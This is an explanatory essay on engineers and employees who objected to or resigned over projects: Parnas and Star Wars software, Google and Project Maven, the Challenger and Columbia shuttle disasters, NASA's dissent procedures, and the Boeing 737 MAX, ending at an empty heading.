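In March 1983 President Reagan asked scientists to find a way of making nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The resulting research programme was the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars. Sensors would detect a Soviet missile attack, and weapons in space and on the ground would shoot down the missiles and their warheads. Computers would have to coordinate the sensors and weapons, so in 1985 the Pentagon office in charge appointed a panel to advise on the computing.

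One member was David Parnas, a professor at the University of Victoria in Canada who had worked for years on software for American military aircraft. He resigned on 28 June after attending one meeting. Parnas said he did not object to weapons development in general, but that nobody would ever have good reason to trust the antimissile software (Mohr, 1985, *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible*, New York Times).

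Parnas (1985) submitted eight essays with his resignation, under the title *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*. He began by explaining why software is less reliable than other engineering products. In a bridge, small changes in load produce small changes in stress, so if it safely carries ten tonnes and twelve tonnes, an engineer can be confident about eleven. In software, however, one changed digit can send a program down an entirely different path, so success in two similar cases guarantees little about a third.

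Engineers can trust a device with a handful of possible states because they can test every one, but large programs have far too many states to test. A program whose behaviour depends on 100 independent yes-or-no conditions has 2<sup>100</sup> possible combinations, or about 10<sup>30</sup>. Testing a billion of them every second would take roughly 40 trillion years. Dividing a program into small modules helps, but errors also arise from how the modules interact.

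Programmers cope by using their software and repairing the faults they find. Parnas described helicopters taking programmers to Navy ships, and debugging notes on the walls of trucks that had carried computers in Vietnam. The first realistic test of a missile defence would be a nuclear war, which might last half an hour, too short a time to repair a program. The enemy could also use unfamiliar decoys or destroy part of the computer network, so programmers could not know in advance what conditions their software would have to handle.

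Parnas only needed to show that the government could not know whether the shield would work. Reagan wanted the United States to rely on the shield, but without that knowledge it would have to keep its nuclear missiles. Reagan's goal would therefore not have been met even if the system happened to contain no serious errors.

Commander James Offutt, the official who received the letter, agreed that existing programming techniques would probably be unreliable. But he replied that SDI was a research programme meant to find better ones, and that computer simulations could provide realistic tests. Parnas thought simulation inadequate because its writers could include only the attacks they had thought of, and the enemy would be trying to surprise them.

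The remaining panel members gave a fuller answer in December in the Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985). They concluded that the software was within reach of technology that could be developed over the next several years, but only if contractors changed their approach. Contractors had been designing the weapons and sensors first and leaving the software for later, which the panel thought might never produce reliable software "at any cost".

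The panel proposed a looser design, in which groups of satellites would fight largely independently. Without central coordination, two groups might sometimes shoot at the same warhead. The panel estimated that tight coordination improved performance by only about 20% in such cases, and considered simpler software worth the loss. A loose design would also be easier to test. The panel hoped to judge a missile defence from tests of its parts, as planners can with a force of missiles. If one missile hits its target in 16 of 20 tests, they can estimate how the whole force will perform, provided that one missile's failure does not cause another's.

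This answered part of Parnas's argument by removing many of the interactions that make large programs unpredictable. But the calculation works only if failures are independent, and satellites running the same program could all make the same mistake about an unfamiliar decoy. The panel accepted that the system could never be tested at full scale short of war. That December, Parnas told a Senate subcommittee that his criticisms also applied to decentralised designs (Gordon, 1985, *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan*).

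At the same hearing, Solomon Buchsbaum of Bell Laboratories pointed out that the American telephone network worked well despite occasional component failures. Parnas answered that people had used the network extensively, and that it did not have to work while an enemy was trying to break it.

The two sides also judged the system by different standards. Parnas took Reagan's public promise literally, and he had the stronger case against it. The Eastport group had a more modest aim, to shoot down enough warheads that Soviet planners could not count on a successful attack, and it had a reasonable case that even an imperfect system could complicate an attack. In 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment came closer to Parnas's view, concluding that there was a significant chance of catastrophic software failure the first time the system was used in war.

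### The boycott and the fate of Star Wars

A larger protest was developing in universities at the same time. In the spring of 1985, the Pentagon began recruiting academic scientists for SDI research and soon publicly described their response as overwhelming. Faculty at Cornell and the University of Illinois organised a pledge in reply. Signatories promised "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds", partly because they thought taking the money would lend their universities' names to the programme. *The Strategic Defense Initiative* (Thomsen 2018) reproduces the full text of the pledge.

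By May 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed a pledge to refuse SDI money, including majorities in 59 physics departments, according to Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*. They were refusing to join the programme, so few of them had to give up a job. Scientists at industrial and national laboratories organised a separate letter to Congress without the pledge. They usually had little control over who funded their work, and for some, promising to refuse SDI money could have amounted to promising to resign.

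Few people made that sacrifice. Ruquist, a physicist at a major SDI contractor, resigned in February 1987 so that he could criticise the programme in public. He believed he might be the first person to leave the defence establishment to do this, and wrote that the decision had profoundly affected his family and career. Parnas gave up much less. He left a panel that paid its members $1,000 a day, but kept his professorship. In *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors* (1987), he said he had expected to lose all his military contracts immediately and was surprised when he did not. His protest was influential mainly because he was an expert on military software who had worked for the Pentagon for years. He also told the Los Angeles Times, in *Doubting Consultant Quits 'Star Wars' Panel*, that he was willing to stake his professional reputation on the programme's failure.

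Public opinion changed little after months of publicity about Parnas. In January 1985, 62% of Americans surveyed by CBS News and the New York Times thought a Star Wars system could work, and in November 58% still did. Physicists were more sceptical. In a survey of 549 members of the American Physical Society, 54% called SDI a step in the wrong direction and 29% disagreed. But 77% supported basic laboratory research on it, and the programme was paying for a growing share of American physics.

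The United States never built the shield Reagan had described. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush reduced the aim to stopping limited attacks, and in 1993 the Clinton administration replaced the SDI office. It is hard to attribute much of this to Parnas. The Soviet Union had collapsed, the system was extremely expensive, and many of the proposed weapons had proved difficult to build. Congress had also started cutting SDI budgets before he resigned.

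Missile defence itself survived. Sciolino (2000) reported in *Critics Asking Clinton To Stop Advancing Missile Plan* that in July 2000 three scientific organisations were still urging President Clinton not to deploy a smaller system. The United States installed its first long-range interceptors in Alaska in 2004, and in January 2025 President Trump ordered work on a new national shield.

Parnas's clear success was informing outsiders. Other computer scientists also doubted the software, but the Pentagon had chosen Parnas as an adviser, and he explained the problems in detail to senators and newspaper readers. The government did not stop the programme or adopt new rules because of him. It later backed away from the goal of a complete shield, which could count as a correction, but other causes played a much larger part.

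### Google and Project Maven

Project Maven is a Pentagon programme, begun in 2017, that uses machine learning to identify objects in drone video and other military imagery. Google supplied some of the early technology, and many of its employees learned about the contract only in early 2018. In a letter, employees asked the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract and promise that Google would never build technology for war. More than 3,000 had signed by early April, when the New York Times reported on the letter, and the number later reached about 4,000. In mid-May Gizmodo reported that about a dozen employees were resigning. On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019.

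The petition, the press coverage and the resignations all came within three months, so we can't tell from the timing alone which of them changed Google's mind. The lost labour can hardly have mattered, since Google had more than 80,000 employees and could easily replace the dozen who resigned. There is better evidence that publicity mattered. In September 2017, before anyone had protested, a senior Google scientist emailed colleagues urging them to avoid mentioning AI when they announced the deal, because she feared how the press would treat it. Greene reportedly told staff in June 2018 that the backlash had been terrible for the company.

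The resignations may still have made the petition more persuasive. Most employees risked little by signing a letter, but the people who resigned gave up jobs at one of the best-paying companies in the world. Managers could reasonably wonder how many of the 4,000 signatories would follow. If even one in ten had, Google would have lost 400 people, including researchers its competitors wanted to hire. But more of the pressure on Google probably came from the petition and the publicity than from the resignations.

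Such victories have since become less common. Abdalla (2025), in *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers' Resistance Guide*, examined 153 protest actions by Google and Microsoft workers that American newspapers had reported up to March 2025. Anonymous leaks and quiet internal protests such as petitions each made up 22%, and lawsuits 16%. Resignations appeared in significant numbers only after 2015. Because the count relies on newspaper coverage, it probably misses many small protests and quiet departures. Abdalla argues that companies have adapted by retaliating more often and by signing contracts they cannot cancel in response to worker pressure. Google's staff had a better chance in 2018 because the contract they opposed was small and due to expire.

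Google also changed its rules. On 7 June 2018 Pichai published AI principles that included a promise not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. He added that Google would keep working with the military in other areas. Google had made this promise on its own and could withdraw it without anyone else's consent, which it did in February 2025 by removing the list of forbidden uses. Two senior executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments to support national security.

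Project Maven continued after Google left, and Palantir, a data-analysis company with long-standing military business, took on a central role. Google had told its employees that its contract was worth $9 million. By 2025 the Pentagon had raised the ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract to about $1.3 billion. Google's withdrawal delayed the work at most until the military found other suppliers.

In the war with Iran that began in February 2026, Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Officials quoted in the press have blamed outdated intelligence and too much reliance on AI, while Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

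The protest at Google therefore ended the company's work on Maven, but the military went on using it. Employees also won new rules, which Google later abandoned. Outsiders learned about the contract too, but from the press and the petition, before anyone was known to have resigned. The dozen who left can claim some credit for Google's decision and the rules. They had no comparable influence over the Pentagon, which could hire another company.

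## What happened to the engineers who objected before Challenger and Columbia?

The engineers who tried to prevent NASA's two space shuttle disasters wrote memos, argued on conference calls and asked for photographs, but they did not resign in protest. Their managers overruled them. Challenger broke apart on 28 January 1986 and Columbia on 1 February 2003, each with a crew of seven. Of the three best-known objectors, only Roger Boisjoly left his employer over the affair, and only after the accident. These are mainly cases of people objecting from inside, so we can only guess what a resignation would have achieved.

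### The seals and the cold

Morton Thiokol, a contractor in Utah, built the shuttle's two booster rockets in steel segments, which workers stacked at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida. Two rubber O-rings, one behind the other, sealed each joint. At ignition, gas pressure pushed the first ring into a gap that was widening as the joint flexed, so the ring had to move within a fraction of a second. Boisjoly, a Thiokol seal expert, had some confidence in the joint if the ring sealed within 0.17 seconds. If it took longer, he feared the second ring might not work either.

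Cold slows the ring because it hardens the rubber. In testimony printed in the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, Boisjoly compared it to "trying to shove a brick into a crack versus a sponge". He had seen the effect after a shuttle launch in January 1985, when the seals were at 53°F (12°C), the coldest for any launch up to then. When he inspected the recovered boosters, he found jet-black grease between the rings, which showed that hot gas had got past the first one.

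On 31 July Boisjoly warned Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, that the seals could fail disastrously (*Memo from R. M. Boisjoly to R. K. Lund*, 1985). Boisjoly's boss stamped the memo "company private", and few people saw it. Still, Boisjoly says in his account for the Online Ethics Center that Thiokol officially formed a team to work on the seals after the memo, when an earlier attempt to form one had virtually failed on 19 July. But the boosters kept flying while the team worked. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, had formally restricted launches because of the damaged seals, then waived the restriction for six flights in a row. The officials above him who approved launches did not know about the restriction or the waivers.

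### The night of 27 January 1986

The forecast for Challenger's launch was about 26°F (−3°C). Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at Kennedy, heard from Utah that the engineers were worried and asked for a conference call with NASA. He wanted the engineers, not the programme managers, to decide what temperature was safe. The main call began at 8:45 p.m. and linked Utah, Kennedy and the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which was responsible for the boosters. After the engineers presented their charts, Lund recommended against launching below 53°F because Thiokol's boosters had never flown in colder conditions.

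NASA's managers attacked the reasoning. One person pointed out that gas had also leaked past a ring on a flight at 75°F, and argued that cold could hardly be the explanation. Boisjoly answered that the leak on the cold flight had been much worse, but when asked to quantify the danger he said he couldn't. The engineers had concentrated on the flights with damage, which hid the link with temperature. A chart of all the flights might have helped him. The commission later compared every earlier flight and found heat damage to the seals on all four launches below 65°F, but on only three of the twenty warmer ones.

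George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule the night before a launch, and that the rule might delay the shuttle until April. Thiokol then asked for five minutes off the line.

The break lasted about half an hour. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued their case again with a sketch and photographs, and stopped when they saw that they were persuading no one. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager in the room, said it was time for a management decision and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund changed his mind. He told the commission that Thiokol had always had to show NASA that its boosters were ready to fly, but that night it had ended up trying to prove that they would fail. Nobody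 could have proved that, since five of the joints did not fail the next day, as the physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out to Boisjoly.

At about 11 p.m. Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programme, read out a new recommendation to launch. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior at Marshall, asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, and nobody spoke. Boisjoly disagreed, but he believed that he had made his case and that managers were entitled to decide.

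McDonald kept arguing at Kennedy, telling the NASA managers that if anything went wrong, he would not want to explain the decision to a board of inquiry. They replied that it was not his concern. When NASA asked for Thiokol's approval in writing, McDonald refused to sign and his supervisor signed instead, according to The Salt Lake Tribune (2021). Mulloy testified that he knew of no such request to McDonald, and that Kilminster normally signed these documents. Any refusal delayed NASA very little, because Kilminster's signed fax arrived within about half an hour of the end of the call.

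McDonald's opposition was also less clear to people listening in Alabama than to those in the room with him. Just before the break he had asked Kilminster to consider Hardy's point that the second ring was in position to seal if the first one leaked. Hardy took this as an argument for launching.

### Could a resignation have stopped the launch?

Thiokol reversed itself less than eleven hours before the scheduled lift-off. A resignation could have made a difference only if it reached someone with the power to stop the countdown.

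Boisjoly's resignation would probably not have made a difference. He would have handed it to the managers in Utah who had just overruled him, and they no longer needed his work that night because the charts were finished. NASA would have heard nothing about it unless he had telephoned someone there himself.

Lund was better placed, and he did not need to resign. Hardy had told everyone on the call that he would not go against the contractor, so NASA would very likely have waited if Thiokol had stuck to its first recommendation. Mason could have overruled Lund, but if Lund had threatened to leave, Mason would have had to send NASA a launch recommendation that his own head of engineering had quit over. Of the possible resignations that night, Lund's threat seems the most likely to have delayed the launch.

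McDonald had another way to raise the objections, because he was in Florida with the people running the launch. Around midnight he overheard part of a call between Mulloy, Reinartz and Arnold Aldrich, the manager of the whole shuttle programme. Mulloy and Reinartz told Aldrich about bad weather for the booster recovery ships, but apparently not about the O-rings. Aldrich, his superior Jesse Moore and the launch director, Gene Thomas, all testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. Thomas said that he would not have launched below 53°F if he had. The Rogers Commission thought it highly unlikely that the people who made the decision would have launched if they had known all the facts.

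Aldrich would have learned the most important of those facts if McDonald had resigned and told him why, but also if McDonald had phoned him and kept his job. Resigning would have made the warning harder to dismiss as routine caution, but getting the information to Aldrich mattered more than resigning.

The officials' testimony deserves some skepticism, because after seven deaths each had a strong reason to say he would have stopped the launch. William Lucas, the director of Marshall, said he was certain he would have objected had he known that almost all of Thiokol's engineers were opposed. Yet at about five on the morning of the launch, he learned that some people at Thiokol had at first advised against launching below 53°F. He did nothing because he had also seen Kilminster's signed approval. Aldrich might have reacted the same way. The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger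 Launch Decision* (1996) that NASA and Thiokol had gradually come to accept damaged seals as normal, and a resignation at midnight might not have changed an attitude formed over years. A resignation that reached Aldrich would have had a real chance of delaying the launch, but it was far from certain to do so.

Bob Ebeling, the Thiokol engineer who had first raised the alarm about the forecast, beat his hands on the dashboard during the drive to work that morning and said that everyone was going to die (Michigan Public, 2026). Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off.

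### Why McDonald came back and Boisjoly did not

McDonald spoke up at one of the commission's early hearings to reveal that Thiokol had first recommended against the launch. William Rogers, the chairman, asked him to come down to the floor and repeat it. On 25 February Boisjoly read his 1985 memo to the commission. Both men were whistleblowers who still worked at Thiokol. McDonald disliked the word and preferred "truth tellers", according to the U.S. Army's *Natick hosts engineer who warned of Space Shuttle Challenger disaster*.

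Thiokol demoted McDonald and put Boisjoly on indefinite leave, according to Engineers Ireland. Edward Markey, a Massachusetts congressman, then introduced a resolution that threatened to bar the company from future NASA contracts over its treatment of McDonald and any other engineers who spoke freely. Thiokol gave way and promoted McDonald to vice president. He led the redesign of the joints, which worked when the shuttle returned to flight in 1988, and stayed with the company until 2001 (KPBS obituary, 2021). McDonald had expected to lose his job. He recalled that the commission and certain members of Congress "really read the riot act" to his managers (Press Herald).

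Markey wanted Thiokol to reinstate Boisjoly too, but Boisjoly never resumed his career there. He was cut off from work with NASA and shunned by colleagues, and the disaster had badly affected his health. In January 1987 he sued the company for more than $1 billion, partly under the False Claims Act, which lets private citizens sue contractors for defrauding the government. A federal judge dismissed his suits in 1988, ruling that Thiokol's certificate of the boosters' readiness expressed an engineering judgement, not a fact that could be true or false. That year the American Association for the Advancement of Science gave him its award for scientific freedom and responsibility, and he spent much of his later life lecturing on engineering ethics.

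With only two men to compare, any explanation is partly a guess. McDonald had directed the whole booster project, and Thiokol needed NASA and Congress to trust its new joint. Putting the man who had opposed the launch in charge of the repair was about the most convincing way to earn that trust. Boisjoly was a specialist who would have gone back to working every day with people he had contradicted in public. Congress could make the company restore a title by threatening its contracts, but it couldn't make colleagues welcome him. By suing, Boisjoly also left a sympathetic forum for a court that applied narrow legal tests.

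The engineers' objections did not stop the Challenger launch. The joint's failure destroyed the shuttle, so it would have needed a redesign no matter who testified. But outsiders learned from the engineers' testimony that NASA and Thiokol had received a specific warning the night before, which shifted the inquiry's focus from the faulty joint to the flawed decision to launch.

### Columbia and the photographs nobody took

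Seventeen years later, a large piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank 82 seconds after launch and hit the left wing. Engineers saw the strike on film the next day. Boeing analysts estimated that the foam was travelling at about 500 miles per hour, but no camera had a clear view of the damage. The accident board's account, reprinted by Spaceflight Now, lists three separate requests for military images of the shuttle in orbit.

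Rodney Rocha, NASA's chief engineer for the shuttle's heat protection system, made the third request for photographs on 21 January. He co-chaired the team assessing the strike, and every member supported him. Photographs would have reduced the team's guesswork. Its main tool, a computer model called Crater, had predicted damage deeper than the thickness of the shuttle's protective tiles. But the model's makers had calibrated it on debris hundreds of times smaller, and it usually overestimated damage, so the team discounted the result.

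Linda Ham, who chaired the mission's management team, cancelled the effort to get images on 22 January, about 90 minutes after another manager had started it. She had asked several managers whether they had a "requirement" for pictures, and none did, but she never asked Rocha's team. Engineers then learned that they would have to show a "mandatory need" for the photographs, but they could not prove the damage was serious without them. The board noticed the same reversal of the burden of proof that Lund had described after Challenger.

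Rocha wrote an email calling the decision wrong and "bordering on irresponsible". In it he cited NASA's safety posters, which told staff to speak up if something was unsafe. He printed the email and showed it to a colleague, but never sent it, because he did not want to bypass the chain of command. The next day a colleague in mission operations offered to try to get the images through her own channels. Rocha declined because he thought the programme's managers would still have to agree.

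Rocha was not certain that the crew would die. On 26 January he spoke to two Boeing analysts and became more comfortable with their assessment. The next day he and several other engineers agreed that the strike did not endanger the flight, though most still wanted the pictures. An engineer who believes that has little reason to resign. Rocha could more realistically have sent the email or called Ham directly. Some of his teammates told investigators that they had kept quiet for fear of ridicule.

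Columbia broke up while returning to Earth on 1 February, after hot gas entered through a hole in the wing. Ham and others had assumed that they could do nothing about serious damage even if they found it. The board later concluded that a rescue by the shuttle Atlantis would have been difficult but feasible if NASA had recognised the damage early enough. Rocha stayed at NASA. The agency released his email at the end of March, and the email became some of the best-known evidence of how NASA had treated its engineers.

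### Giving dissent a procedure

Sally Ride, an astronaut who served on both accident inquiries, heard "echoes" of Challenger in Columbia, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003). The board found that NASA lacked checks and balances and that its safety staff had been present but passive. A month after the report, the members of NASA's outside safety panel resigned.

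NASA made changes that affect dissent. It gave engineering and safety specialists a chain of command and funding separate from those of the programmes they oversee, which it calls technical authority. A manager in Mulloy's position should no longer be able to waive a safety restriction without those specialists' consent. In 2003 NASA also set up the NASA Engineering and Safety Center. Its engineers run their own tests and analyses and can take up a concern from anyone in the agency.

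The last change was a formal process for dissenting opinions. Someone who thinks a decision is wrong can ask for a review, and the two sides then present the facts they agree on and their competing positions to the next level of management. The dissenter can appeal as far as the head of NASA. This gives an engineer like Rocha the right to go over a manager's head.

An early sign that this could work came in 2006. Bryan O'Connor, NASA's top safety official, had deferred to the shuttle's managers over the Columbia images, but this time he and the chief engineer formally opposed launching Discovery because of the risk from foam. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, and the flight went well. Unlike Aldrich in 1986, Griffin knew who disagreed and why.

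### Dissent at NASA in 2025 and 2026

On 21 July 2025, NASA employees used the procedure for a much broader protest. In the Voyager Declaration, they objected to budget cuts, cancelled missions and the weakening of technical authority. They submitted it as a formal dissent to the interim administrator, Sean Duffy, and to members of Congress who oversee NASA, according to Stand Up for Science's *Statement of Solidarity and Support* (2025). Scientific American (2025) reported that 156 of the 287 signatories were anonymous. They had reason to be careful, since the Environmental Protection Agency had just put more than 100 employees on leave for signing a similar document. The declaration is a poor test of whether the procedure catches technical errors, because the White House and Congress set NASA's budget. But most of the signatories were not persuaded that it was safe to give their names,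 even though the procedure is meant to protect dissenters.

The dispute over Artemis II was closer to what the reformers had in mind. In 2022 the uncrewed Artemis I capsule returned from the Moon with chunks missing from its heat shield. NASA blamed gas trapped inside the material. It decided to fly four astronauts on Artemis II with the same type of shield, but on a different path through the atmosphere. Charles Camarda, a former astronaut and heat-shield researcher who flew on the first shuttle mission after Columbia, publicly called this plan "crazy".

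On 8 January 2026 NASA's new administrator, Jared Isaacman, brought Camarda together with the agency's experts and two reporters. Isaacman said at the start that he accepted the decision to fly and hoped that access to the experts would ease the critics' concerns, according to Behind the Black's *Isaacman okays flying Artemis-2 manned, despite heat shield questions*. Camarda's account, in *Artemis II Heatshield Concerns*, is more hostile. He says that he could not present his case and that the NASA Engineering and Safety Center did not get to present its results. He also says that programme leaders had dismissed a formal dissent about the shield's design years earlier, and that the head of an independent review had ruled out dissenting opinions in its report. These are one critic's claims, and a meeting held after the decision may be poor evidence about the arguments that came before it.

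Artemis II returned safely in April, but that alone does not settle who was right. One critic had told Scientific American that the chance of a heat-shield failure was between one in five and one in 50, and even at those odds the crew would return safely at least four times in five. The condition of the shield is better evidence. NASA (2026) reported in October that the shield had performed as expected. Inspectors counted nine spots where charred material had come away, compared with 103 on Artemis I, according to EconoTimes' *NASA Says Artemis II Shield Had Tenfold Lower Char Loss* (2026). Camarda had predicted that a new path would do little to prevent such losses, but NASA's engineers appear to have been right on that point.

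Camarda's complaint about fear inside NASA doesn't depend on whether he is right about the heat shield. He writes that employees and contractors were afraid to contradict the programme in public, and gives the example of Dan Rasky, a NASA heat-shield expert who had the same concerns. Rasky agreed to a television interview only after he had retired on 31 December 2025. If that account is right, then more than twenty years after Columbia, a senior specialist still thought he had to leave NASA before he could disagree with it in public.

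## Did dissent and departures at Boeing change the 737 MAX?

Two Boeing employees who objected to the company's work on the 737 MAX left before the airliner's first fatal crash. Curtis Ewbank, a flight-deck engineer, later said he quit in 2015 over its design. Ed Pierson, a factory manager, retired early in August 2018 because of how Boeing was building it. As far as the public record shows, neither told a regulator, Congress or the press why he had left until after the second crash. Their departures did not change the aircraft. Their later statements had some effect on the law and the regulator, but much less than the crashes did.

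### One sensor and two crashes

Boeing developed the MAX from a 1960s airliner to compete with the Airbus A320neo. Its engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and sat in a different place, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). If the nose rose too steeply into the oncoming air, MCAS pushed it down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a surface at the tail. MCAS acted without a command from the pilots, and most of them did not know it existed.

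The MAX had two sensors that measured the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. MCAS relied on only one of them. If that sensor gave a falsely high reading, MCAS pushed the nose down in normal flight, and could do so again after the pilots had brought it back up.

A false sensor reading triggered MCAS on a Lion Air jet in Indonesia on 28 October 2018, just after a mechanic had replaced the sensor. An off-duty pilot in the spare seat worked out what to do, and the crew cut the electrical power to the stabiliser. The captain did not mention cutting the power in the maintenance log. The next day a different crew countered MCAS more than 20 times before the same jet crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 a false reading triggered MCAS four times on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX, which crashed six minutes after take-off, killing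 157 people. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had acted.

### The people who asked about the sensor

The employees who came closest to spotting the fatal flaw never became famous. The FAA delegates much of the work of checking a new Boeing airliner to Boeing employees called authorised representatives, who judge whether the design meets FAA rules. Boeing pays them, but in this role they are supposed to represent the FAA.

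In December 2015 one of these representatives asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single angle-of-attack sensor. In 2016 a representative questioned whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly. Both problems occurred in the crashes. Boeing kept the single-sensor design, and the representative did not take the 2016 concerns to the FAA, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote after an 18-month investigation.

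Four representatives also knew about a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. The committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA, though it accepts that not every such failure to report broke the rules.

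If one of these people had resigned in 2016 and told the FAA why, that might have prevented the crashes. But telling the FAA without resigning would have given it the same facts, much as a phone call might have done before Challenger. The questions may also have seemed less alarming at the time than they do now. Engineers raise many doubts about a new aircraft, and someone who receives a plausible answer has little reason to resign.

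Boeing also made MCAS look less important than it was. In June 2013 employees planned to describe it as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". An authorised representative agreed. In March 2016 two senior managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power at low speed. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who approved the request did not learn of the redesign until after the Lion Air crash. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the redesign approval with the request to the FAA.

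### What Ewbank could have revealed in 2015

Ewbank's job was to study past crashes and apply the lessons to new aircraft. He and several colleagues wanted the MAX to have synthetic airspeed, which Boeing had already installed on its 787. An airliner normally calculates its speed from air pressure measured by small tubes on the nose. Synthetic airspeed is a separate estimate based on satellite positioning, the wind, the angle of attack and the direction the aircraft is pointing. Because the estimate needs a reliable angle of attack, the system includes checks that detect a faulty sensor and keep its data from reaching other systems.

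According to Ewbank's complaint, as reported by HeraldNet, managers rejected the idea twice because of its cost and possible effect on pilot training, and the chief project engineer, Michael Teal, then rejected it a third time. Emails from February 2013 support the claim about training. In one, a Boeing technical pilot warned that making the feature standard would probably jeopardise the goal of letting existing 737 pilots switch to the MAX without simulator training.

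Ewbank left in 2015. In a June 2020 letter to a Senate committee, he wrote that he had left in protest at how managers rationalised a poor design. He also said his manager had told him, "People have to die before Boeing will change things." Dominic Gates of The Seattle Times reported the letter in *Boeing whistleblower alleges systemic problems with 737 Max*. Nothing suggests that Ewbank told outsiders any of this in 2015, so his departure was a quiet exit.

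If he had gone public then, he might have drawn attention to how the MAX handled bad sensor data. But he could not have described the version of MCAS involved in the crashes, because managers approved it the year after he left. He would have told the FAA that Boeing had turned down a feature the rules did not require, which is a much weaker warning.

He returned to Boeing in 2018 to work on the 777X airliner. He began drafting an ethics complaint after the Lion Air crash and filed it internally on 29 April 2019, seven weeks after the second crash. Boeing passed it to the Justice Department, according to CNN's *Boeing engineer filed complaint alleging culture of profit over safety* (2019). Newspapers published its contents that October, and the FBI and House investigators then contacted him, as Air Freight News reported. Boeing placed him on leave after the publicity but said he remained an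 employee in good standing.

Ewbank was not sure synthetic airspeed would have prevented the crashes, according to Plant's *Reports say Boeing insider filed safety complaint about Max*. The House committee thought it might have given the Lion Air pilots another clue that a sensor had failed, but the Ethiopian pilots had diagnosed the problem correctly without it. Ewbank's simpler and stronger objection was that Boeing should never have let one unchecked sensor drive a flight control, with or without synthetic airspeed.

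### Pierson and the Renton factory

Pierson was a retired Navy captain who oversaw production support at the 737 factory in Renton, Washington. On 9 June 2018, nearly five months before the first crash, he emailed Scott Campbell, the head of the 737 programme. Late parts had left 38 unfinished aircraft standing outside the factory. Pierson wrote that the workers were exhausted and that schedule pressure was leading people to bypass procedures. He said that for the first time in his life he was hesitant to put his family on a Boeing aircraft, and he recommended stopping the production line.

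Campbell replied the next morning that quality came first. The two men met on 18 July, and Pierson said that the military would stop work over problems like these. According to his testimony to Congress, *Statement of Edward F. Pierson* (2019), Campbell answered, "The military isn't a profit-making organization." That remark rests on Pierson's word, but the surviving emails confirm his warning. Pierson retired on 1 August, several years earlier than planned.

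After the Lion Air crash, Pierson, who no longer worked at Boeing, wrote to its chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, and spoke to its lawyers. One of them replied that the company's data showed no sign of hidden safety defects. On 19 February 2019 Pierson wrote to the whole board and asked it to share his concerns with accident investigators. The second crash came less than three weeks later, and he went to the regulators himself only after that.

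Soon after Pierson's warnings, Boeing built the two aircraft that later crashed. But the House committee found no evidence that the production problems he identified contributed to either crash, and Boeing called any such link "completely unfounded", according to Fox Business' *Boeing 737 whistleblower*. Pierson replied that MCAS was not the first thing to fail, because it had reacted to faulty sensors on two nearly new jets.

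This argument has a gap for Lion Air, because the sensor on the fatal flight did not come from Renton. It was a used part that a Florida company had rebuilt. A mechanic had fitted it the day before to replace the factory's original sensor, which had also proved faulty. The cause of the Ethiopian sensor's failure remains in dispute. Ethiopian investigators blamed an electrical fault, while American and French investigators thought a bird had probably hit the sensor.

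If Campbell had stopped the line as Pierson proposed, fewer MAXs might have been in service by October 2018, but the two jets would have left the factory later with the same flawed MCAS software.

### Barnett and the 787

John Barnett, who often appears in accounts of the MAX, complained about a different aircraft, the 787. As a quality manager at Boeing's 787 plant in South Carolina, he objected to metal shavings left near wiring and to emergency oxygen systems that failed tests. He left in 2017 and spoke to the press in 2019. The FAA upheld some of his concerns. He died in March 2024, during a week of testimony in his retaliation case against Boeing, and the county coroner ruled his death a suicide.

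Another 787 critic, the engineer Martin Bickeboeller, stayed at Boeing. In 2009 he filed internal complaints that wings and other large sections from suppliers did not meet requirements. Boeing took him off the programme and gave him poor performance reviews, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report* (2021). In 2014 he went to the FAA, which confirmed his allegations and issued a corrective action plan. In April 2024 a third engineer, Sam Salehpour, told senators that more than 1,000 787s should be grounded, according to AirlineGeeks' *Boeing Workers Reluctant to Speak Up, FAA Panel Tells Senate*.

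None of these complaints helps to explain the MAX crashes. They do make it harder to dismiss Pierson's account as one factory's bad summer.

### Why the warnings failed

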